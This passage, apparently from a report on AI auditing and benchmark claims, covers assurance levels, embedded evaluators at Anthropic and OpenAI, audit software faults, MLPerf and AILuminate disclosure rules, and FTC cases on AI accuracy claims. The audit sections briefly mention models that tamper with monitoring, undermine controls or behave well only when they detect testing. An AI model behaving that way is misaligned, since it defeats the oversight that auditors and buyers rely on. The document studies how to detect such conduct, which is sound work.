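Other parts of ISO/IEC 42119, still in development at the end of 2025, cover verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. A tender that requires only "testing to ISO/IEC 42119" is therefore too vague, and should name a published part and its date.

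MLCommons is helping to write the series and wants benchmarks such as AILuminate to turn ISO's broad requirements into measurements. Its experience is useful, but it would be supplying a test for a standard it helped write. Buyers should check that the standard leaves room for competing tests.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. It concerns "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

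| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access and evidence | What auditors may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions, the models' written reasoning, the ability to switch filters off, company statements and a few interviews | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, decision records and interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
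| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody foresaw |

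Suppose a developer claims it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release. At AAL-1, auditors run some tests of their own but largely trust the developer's account of what it did. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the developer's tests, read the release records and check that customers are getting the same model. At AAL-3, they follow the decision as the developer makes it and check records of computing power for undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, they assume the developer may have forged its records.

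A company audited at a higher level is not necessarily safer, because the level reflects how thorough the audit was. Auditors could conclude with high assurance, in an AAL-3 audit, that a developer's safeguards are poor. A vendor that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" without the conclusion has not told buyers what the auditors found.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

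### Independence, expertise and money

Under their rules, an auditor's pay must not depend on the findings. Lead auditors may not directly hold shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team must disclose any shares in it. Audit firms must keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. People moving between a developer and an auditor must observe a cooling-off period. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

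The rule against relying too heavily on one client is hard to meet in such a small industry. Other fields typically limit a client's share of a firm's fees to 10% or 15%. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

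Cost is another objection. A million-dollar audit is a minor expense for a leading developer but might lead a startup to abandon a product. The authors propose using the lower levels where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and automating more of the work. They admit that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings, and that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

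Expertise may be harder to obtain than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, at roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, at 15–20. They propose combining specialists with large accounting or security firms, training academics and accrediting auditors. Under their proposal, a developer's recent employees could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. A lead auditor might then put its name to work done by a subcontractor, which they suggest a requirement to sign the findings could discourage.

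An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again, even if its fee is fixed. Alternatives include payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But the authors found little evidence on how well these alternatives work. They recommended none of them and called for urgent research and progress by the end of 2026.

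Even without a fee, an assessor would still need the developer's permission to see its next model. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other assessors, which would gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

### METR at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that give some assessors access but no fee. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

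Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, which quotes Anthropic's announcement.

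Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison overstates the team's authority, since a bank can't send its regulator away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any power METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

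Gyges is right about authority, but METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A finding that threatened to delay a product would be a harder test of METR's independence.

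METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for just over eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

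In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster.

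METR also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. The work began two months before the announcement, so different terms may have applied. An insurer or buyer should therefore read the redaction statement in each report rather than assume the general terms applied.

The amount hidden can vary greatly. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of that report could weigh most of the important evidence themselves, whereas readers of the November report have to rely much more on METR's judgement.

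### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its access differs considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

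| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Duration | Ongoing; just over eleven weeks for the first report | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None for the first report, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
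| Redaction | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the first report | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can take disputes to the same committee. Transluce also promises to report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

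*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a longer pilot, in which Apollo sends six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Six people would be 30–40% of Apollo's staff, by the January estimate of its size. Apollo may also explain the limits of its work publicly.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

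### What a relying party can infer

On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's work at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, including months of access and staff interviews. Transluce's pilot seems closer to AAL-1, although it includes some internal documents. Neither comes near the continuous, unrestricted access of AAL-3, so neither assessor could rule out deliberate concealment.

An insurer reading METR's report can infer that specialists with wide access reached the stated conclusion, but it can't check most of the reasoning where Anthropic has redacted the evidence. The insurer should learn from Transluce's report whether OpenAI's tests work well on the released models Transluce examined. It will learn nothing from the report about OpenAI's internal models, however good Transluce's work on those models is. If OpenAI requests a delay, the findings may come out after a buyer has signed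 a contract.

None of these assessments is a certificate, and none measures how well a chatbot does a particular customer's work. They are more relevant to risks that a customer can't test for, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

Access alone doesn't make an assessment reliable. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. A judgement based on fifteen interviews is hard for others to repeat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. This would also help buyers see exactly which claim an assessor had confirmed.

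### When employees talk to assessors

Assessors inside a company depend on employees to tell them about problems missing from the documents. The Associated Press reported a dispute over such contact in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

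The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less. The protocols OpenAI published in November include a section on discussions with employees, and Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anyone relying on an assessment should look for a statement from the assessor on whether it could speak to staff freely and without managers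 present.

### When the audit itself is wrong

An assessor can be independent and still reach a wrong conclusion because of faulty software. In July 2026, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined a common way of auditing benchmarks. The auditor changes the wording or format of each question, which should leave the score alone, and then changes its meaning, which should usually move it. The results give a ratio:

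change in score from new meanings / larger of the changes from new wording and new format.

A ratio above 1 suggests that the model responds more to meaning than to presentation. Li and colleagues calculated it for two small open models on five safety benchmarks, using 200 questions from each, and recorded what went wrong in their own audit. They found five types of failure:

| Failure | Example |
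|---|---|
| Changes never reach the scorer | The scoring program ignored every change to the answer labels in two benchmarks |
| The program can't read the answers | It understood only 44% of one model's answers in one benchmark and marked the rest wrong |
| Scoring departs from the benchmark's design | A model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotypes, seemingly for fairness, because the program treated the stereotyped sentence as correct |
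| The uncertainty calculation breaks up pairs | An older program sampled original and altered questions separately instead of keeping each pair together |
| The ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | In a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when a person's group changes, so fairness lowers the ratio |

They introduced one of the faults while fixing another. A new program looked for the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" only among a model's 50 most probable next tokens. Usually neither word was there, so the program returned a default answer. As a result, changes of wording and format appeared to have no effect on the score, and changes of meaning to move it by 0.2. The formula divides the second effect by the first and replaces a zero denominator with 0.01, so this fault alone would produce an impressive ratio of 20.

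Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmatory:

1. The changes reach the scorer in more than 80% of cases, and any program that extracts answers from text can read at least 95% of them.
2. The original score is at least two standard errors better than a trivial strategy such as guessing.
3. Changes of wording or format move the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio doesn't depend on a tiny denominator.
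4. The uncertainty calculation keeps each original question together with its altered versions.
5. The auditor states whether a good model's answers should change with the meaning.
6. After every repair to the scoring, the auditor inspects the output and adds a test that would catch the same fault again.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified as confirmatory, and none could have, because the researchers had proposed the last two checks but not fully implemented them. Three combinations were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. The two exploratory results, both on a benchmark about common misconceptions, had ratios of 13.04 and 8.33 and could qualify once the last two checks are in place.

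The case study shows that a broken program can produce a plausible figure. It is not evidence that the five benchmarks are invalid, and it is too small to show how common such faults are elsewhere. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a history of the faults they found, including the wrong number that readers would have seen and how much the repair changed it. A buyer could accept only audits that include this history.

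Even with correct software, an auditor may test the wrong cases. Many auditors choose each new question based on earlier answers, which is efficient but invalidates ordinary significance tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves part of this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the system performs well for every sizeable group of cases.

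Suppose the vendor claims at least 90% accuracy for every such group, and the auditor bets that accuracy is only 70% for some. The auditor starts with one point. Each wrong answer multiplies the points by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct answer by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 5%, whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever it stops testing. Four wrong answers and five correct ones give 3⁴ × 0.78⁵ ≈ 23 points, so nine cases can be enough to reject the vendor's claim.

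Confirming the claim is much harder. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing such an audit shows that the system is sound across all sizeable groups only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failing group, and only as the number of tests grows. An auditor who asks fifty questions about common medicines and finds no errors may never have asked about the rare drug interactions where the chatbot fails.

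## Reporting test conditions and policing public claims

A buyer who sees only a score can't tell how well anyone tested the system. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, came from different harnesses. Several public bodies have published lists of what evaluators should disclose, but following them is voluntary. Disclosure can become mandatory when a benchmark operator makes it a condition of using the benchmark's name, or when a consumer-protection agency asks a company for the evidence behind an advertisement.

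### What a report should contain

Three of the nine practices in AI 800-2, NIST's draft guide to benchmarking language models, concern analysing and reporting results. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST wants evaluators to state the uncertainty of a score, qualify their claims and avoid generalising a result beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST also asks evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

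The Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft gave a good reason to release transcripts. When they read records of AI agents handling simulated airline customers, they found that the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which the agents' accuracy scores did not reveal.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. In early December, the news list of NIST's AI centre showed no final version, though this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the draft. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) also links to the January draft. A vendor that claims to follow AI 800-2 should therefore say which version it means.

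A shorter list comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post written for the same international network. Its minimum is the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The table combines the two lists:

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
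|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | A test of typical users says little about determined attackers, and the reverse |
| Benchmark version, question types, languages and date | Some correct answers change with time or place, such as the name of a prime minister |
| Model version, settings and prompts | Others need these to repeat the test or compare it with their own use |
| Scoring method, and how far people checked it | An automated grader can make the same mistake throughout |
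| For agents, the scaffold, budget, stopping conditions and internet access | More time or money can raise the score, and an agent with internet access may find the answers |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | A small lead may be luck |
| Results for each question, and transcripts | Readers can compare two systems question by question and see how they fail |
| Known limits | Readers need to know where the result may not apply |
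| The evaluator's ties to the developer | An interested evaluator may call for a second test |
| What the evaluator withheld, and why | Readers can then distinguish secrecy from carelessness |

The Canadian post also says evaluators should not publish questions about making weapons, methods that defeat a model's safeguards, or enough of a test set to contaminate future models. They should instead describe how they made and validated the questions, and perhaps add invented examples. They can give more detail to governments and to the developer, who needs to know about the weaknesses to fix them. MLCommons could therefore keep AILuminate's official prompts secret and still satisfy the list.

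### How often developers disclose the conditions

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of what evaluators disclose. The project gathers published results into one database and marks what is missing. In June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

The standard for reproducibility was very low. An ordinary result had to report only the temperature and the maximum answer length, and an agent result also had to report the harness, the plan for the evaluation and its limits. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required item. Temperature was missing from 93.9%, and no agent result included the plan or the limits.

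The database had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders' entries had an average of 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, while the developers' entries had none.

Zero is so low that it probably reflects the researchers' method as well as the developers' behaviour. The researchers relied on converters for common test programs, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers, so a developer that gave its settings in an appendix to a long PDF may count as having disclosed nothing. The figures therefore measure what readers can find in organised public records, not everything developers have published. That difference may matter little to a procurement officer who has one afternoon to compare five vendors.

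The benchmarks also had little documentation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or about three of the 28 fields. The researchers had created at least one field themselves for voluntary disclosures, so it was empty for every benchmark.

Readers can rarely make up for missing details by finding a second test result, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those gaps must be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't adjust for the number of questions in a benchmark. But without the test settings, readers can't tell which gaps are due to chance and which to differences in method.

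*Evaluation Cards* displays these omissions but, by design, issues no grades and sets no pass mark, so a company that discloses nothing loses only some reputation.

### How a trademark becomes a disclosure rule

MLCommons has more leverage because it owns the name MLPerf. It lets companies use the name to state a score factually if they follow its messaging guidelines. The November 2025 version requires a company to name the organisation that submitted the result, the benchmark and its version, and the system under test, all in the main text, table or figure. A legible footnote must add the division, the scenario (if any), the result's identification number, the date and source of retrieval, and a trademark notice.

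Anyone who runs an MLPerf test without submitting the result for review must put the word "unverified" next to every score and add the sentence "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." These labels don't quite fit the result NVIDIA announced in November 2026 as provisional pending peer review. MLCommons wrote the guidelines when results stayed private until review ended, and rolling submissions presumably need another label.

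The guidelines restrict comparisons more tightly than single scores:

- A company may compare an MLPerf result only with another MLPerf result for the same benchmark and scenario, from a compatible version.
- It must point out any difference in version, division, availability category, scenario, verification or number of chips.
- If it compares an open result with a closed one, it must explain why the open result would not qualify as closed.
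- If a submitter compares performance per watt, it must use the power measured by MLPerf's method, not the rating on the chip.

An example in the guidelines shows how much the last rule can matter. One system processes 1,000 images per second with a chip rated at 250 watts, and another processes 900 with a chip rated at 150 watts. Dividing speed by the chip's rating gives 4 and 6 images per second per watt, so the second system looks 50% more efficient. But the complete systems draw 500 and 400 watts, so the true figures are 2 and 2.25, and the second system is only 12.5% more efficient.

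MLCommons also bars submitters from publishing results before the official date, and anyone who did not submit must wait another two weeks. This gives the reviewed results some time without competition from unreviewed ones.

Anyone, including a customer, can report a violation. Outsiders have no right to object to an MLPerf result itself, so a buyer may find it easier to challenge an advertisement than the number in it. MLCommons' executive director and the chairs of the relevant working group decide whether a violation occurred. The company must remove the material within three business days of hearing from MLCommons. If the company made the claim at a conference, the working group can tell it to issue a public correction. MLCommons can also criticise the company publicly, refuse its future submissions or, after repeated violations, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

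The threats work best against companies that want to submit again. A firm that never submits has little to fear except a lawsuit, and trademark law generally lets people use a name to refer to the thing it names. MLCommons might therefore struggle in court against a truthful claim that only lacked a footnote. In practice, enforcement probably depends on competitors, who read each other's advertisements closely and can complain by email.

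MLCommons disclaims responsibility for any product that people buy, or decide not to buy, because of its results.

### Rewriting a marketing sentence

Suppose the server maker whose corrected result was 96,000 tokens per second is called Northfield, and its machine the N8. Its marketing department writes:

> The N8 is the world's fastest AI server, with 96,000 tokens per second on MLPerf.

A reader can't tell which model the server ran, which version of the benchmark Northfield used or whether anyone reviewed the result. "World's fastest" has to go, because MLPerf has results only for machines that somebody entered, and Northfield may not compare its score with other kinds of test. Even the grammar breaks a rule, since MLCommons doesn't allow "MLPerf" to stand alone as a noun. A version that complies might read:

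> Northfield achieved a verified score of 96,000 tokens per second on the MLPerf® Inference v6.0 Llama 2 70B benchmark using an N8 server.
>
> Footnote: Verified MLPerf® v6.0 Inference Closed, Llama 2 70B, Offline. Retrieved from the MLCommons results page on 10 April 2026, entry 6.0-0045. (MLCommons' trademark notice follows.)

If Northfield wants to mention its rival's 95,500 tokens per second, it must check that the two results are compatible and state any differences, such as the number of chips. It could then say that the N8 was about 0.5% faster. If Northfield had run the test without submitting the result, it would have to call the score unverified in both the sentence and the footnote.

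The rules are fussy enough that MLCommons doesn't always follow them itself. Its model sentence for comparing two companies leaves out the version number.

### AILuminate's ban on unofficial results

MLCommons is stricter about its safety benchmark. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* "strictly" prohibit anyone from publishing results from the demo tests, the practice tests or any part of the benchmark, unless they are official results that MLCommons has published. A developer may share practice results internally if it labels them unofficial and names the test.

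An official grade comes with conditions much like MLPerf's. The company must state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, and the exact system, and give the retrieval date in a footnote. It may compare grades only if they are for the same version and language. A company whose chatbot earns "Very Good" in English therefore can't use that grade to advertise the chatbot's performance in French.

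The ban makes sense because a developer can repeat the practice test until it gets a score it likes, so advertising that score would mislead buyers even if it were labeled. MLPerf can allow unverified scores partly because a rival with similar equipment can rerun the test.

The ban also covers critics. If a hospital ran the 1,200 demo prompts on a chatbot with a good official grade and found dangerous answers about medicines, the guidelines would forbid it to publish that result. The prompts have an open licence, so the hospital could perhaps publish the answers without presenting them as an AILuminate result, but readers would then find it harder to see that the answers are relevant to the grade. The ban also fits badly with MLCommons' policy on retired versions, which lets scientists publish new results from them under certain conditions. MLCommons could solve the problem by banning unofficial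 results in advertising while allowing them in research that discloses its methods.

### Withdrawals and opt-outs

Rules about wording don't help when a company says nothing about its results. MLPerf doesn't list results that submitters withdraw during review. If eight companies enter and the two slowest withdraw, the sixth-fastest machine appears to be the slowest entered. Buyers may wrongly conclude that it is worse than a machine whose maker withdrew.

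MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the results page for AILuminate 1.0, names three systems that met the conditions for inclusion but have no grade: xAI's Grok-3-Preview-02-24, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS-20250226 and a version of Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super from NVIDIA. According to MLCommons, their providers either explicitly prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results.

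MLCommons doesn't say which providers prohibited benchmarking and which asked for an omission. In the first case there may be no result, while in the second MLCommons may have a poor grade that buyers can't see. A provider could also have an innocent reason, such as being about to replace a preview model. MLCommons could easily mark each system as "not tested" or "tested, result withheld".

Economists have long argued that buyers can push vendors to publish their results by assuming the worst about those that don't. A vendor with a mediocre result will then publish it so that buyers don't mistake it for a terrible one, and eventually only the worst vendors withhold theirs. The argument depends on buyers knowing that a vendor had the chance to publish, which they can learn from AILuminate's opt-out list but not from MLPerf's tables.

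### Contracts that forbid publishing tests

A vendor can also restrict its customers from publishing benchmark results. The practice goes back to the database industry. In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbids customers to disclose benchmark results without its consent. Other software companies copied it, and lawyers now call such terms DeWitt clauses.

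Vendors defend clauses that require their consent to publish test results by arguing that an incompetent test can do unfair damage. A customer may configure a database badly or use a prompt that doesn't suit an AI model. But the vendor can give or refuse consent after seeing the result, so it can block careful unfavourable tests as well as careless ones. It can also advertise its own figures while customers who got different results have to keep quiet.

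Amazon's cloud terms are fairer for most of its services. Customers may publish a benchmark if they include everything others need to repeat it, and Amazon may in return test the customer's products and publish the results. The disclosure requirement addresses the risk of a bad test by letting others criticize the method.

Courts have not always upheld the stricter clauses. In 2003, a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made the McAfee antivirus software, from telling users that they could not publish reviews without its consent. The state's attorney general had argued that the wording misled customers about their rights. The decision does not make every DeWitt clause invalid, and a researcher who cannot afford a lawyer may obey a clause even if it is legally doubtful.

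### Substantiation and the Workado case

Consumer-protection law applies whether or not a benchmark has an operator to object when its name is misused. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, expects a company to have a reasonable basis in evidence for an objective advertising claim before publishing it.

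The FTC applied this to an AI accuracy figure in its case against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado sold a detector that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

In its April 2025 complaint against Workado, the FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Workado had told customers that the developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing.

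CyberScoop reported that the FTC called the detector "no better than a coin flip". That comparison is fair if about half of the test texts came from AI, because guessing would then be right about 50% of the time. With a different mixture, accuracy can be more misleading. If people wrote 90 of 100 student essays, a program that labelled every essay human would be 90% accurate without catching any of the AI essays. A useful claim would include the mixture of texts and how often the detector labels human writing as AI.

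The FTC's order became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC's case page lists two public comments on the proposed version. Workado had to retract its claims and notify customers. It may keep selling the detector but may not advertise its accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". Companies that settle with the FTC normally neither admit nor deny the allegations, so the 53% is the agency's figure and no court has tested it.

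What counts as competent evidence for an AI product is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that companies will need information about how the model was trained as well as how it was tested. Workado's case supports that view, since a company that knew its model was trained on academic text would have had reason to doubt a claim about all text. A vendor that keeps the records in the table above would have some evidence to show an investigator.

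### IntelliVision and the meaning of "bias"

The FTC had announced a similar case in December 2024 against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face-recognition software goes into home security products. The company claimed its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, worked without gender or racial bias and had been trained on millions of faces. It also said a photo or video could not fool the system.

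According to the complaint, the training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and IntelliVision had used software to create variations of those images. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its other claims. It cited NIST's face-recognition tests, in which IntelliVision's algorithms did not rank in the top hundred and had error rates that varied by sex and region of birth. The results of this respected public benchmark contradicted the company's advertising.

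The FTC finalised the order in January 2025 and imposed no fine. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how well it works for different groups, and requires it to back such claims with competent and reliable testing. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but pointed out that unequal error rates are only one possible meaning of bias. In his view, a company that uses an ambiguous word without defining it is responsible for the meanings that customers reasonably give it. The same would presumably apply to "safe", a word that advertisers rarely define, although AILuminate does so at length.

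### Texas and a rate of one in 100,000

The third case concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold generative AI software to summarise patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which would mean that its summaries almost never contained a seriously harmful fabrication.

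Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law. In September 2024 he announced a settlement and said the figures were likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. He did not publish a different rate, so the public has no equivalent of Workado's 53% and can't judge how far off the claim was, if it was wrong at all.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It agreed to a five-year undertaking without a fine. It must define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

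Evidence for such a low rate would be hard to collect. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The meaning of the rate also depends on the unit counted. If the rate applied to sentences and a summary had 20 of them, one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. The settlement is useful because it makes Pieces disclose details like these, which a hospital needs to interpret the number.

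### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI marketing. On 27 August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", which they sold as an AI-powered marketing service. The dispute was about what the service was rather than a test score, but it shows that firms may have to pay money as well as correct an unsupported AI claim.

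A July proposal could take the FTC in a different direction. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency warned companies that changing their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states could deceive consumers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the proposal would make the government the judge of truth. They want the agency to withdraw it and concentrate on protecting consumers.

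A narrower rule would be enough for benchmark claims. If a developer tests a model, then adds a filter to satisfy a state law and keeps advertising the old score, the score is for a system that customers don't get. The FTC could act on that without deciding whether the model's answers are more accurate with or without the filter.

### When a true score supports a false claim

All three companies faced questions about whether their figures or factual statements were right. A company can also mislead with a correct score by drawing too broad a conclusion from it. In the Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest checking for this in three steps. The reader first decides whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The reader then writes down the exact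 claim, and finally asks whether the test supports it.

Their main example is GPQA, which has 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only about 65% correctly. Suppose a model scores 90% and nobody disputes the number. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that a developer might make:

| Claim | Does the score support it? |
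|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | For the most part |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Not without tests in other fields, such as medicine, and questions without answer choices |
| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Largely not, because the test covers neither enough kinds of reasoning nor tasks outside science |

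The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and someone else might rate the second claim more generously. A developer could support the third claim with evidence from other tests. But a higher GPQA score would not help, because even 100% would not show how a model performs on tasks that the benchmark leaves out.

Safety grades can be misread in the same way. MLCommons states on the AILuminate results page that its tests have only "negative predictive power". A poor result reveals a problem, but a good one means only that the test found no critical weakness. A developer whose chatbot earned "Very Good" on AILuminate can therefore report that grade, but can't truthfully say on that basis that "independent testing proves our chatbot is safe". MLCommons requires statements about its results to be clear and correct, so it could demand the removal of the safety claim. No comparable body polices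 how developers use GPQA's name.

Regulators may find the broadest claims the hardest to pursue. If a company says its detector is 98% accurate, that is an objective claim an investigator can test. "Reasons like a scientist" is vague enough for the company to defend as a boast that no reasonable customer takes literally. That defence is weaker when the company prints a benchmark score next to the boast, because readers are then more likely to take the boast as a measured fact.

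## Using benchmark results in procurement

A buyer doesn't have to settle every argument about what a vendor's score proves, because it can test the product on its own work. Published results are mainly useful for deciding which products deserve that effort. A careful purchase has five steps:

1. State the need, including the volume of work and the cost of errors.
2. Shortlist products on published results.
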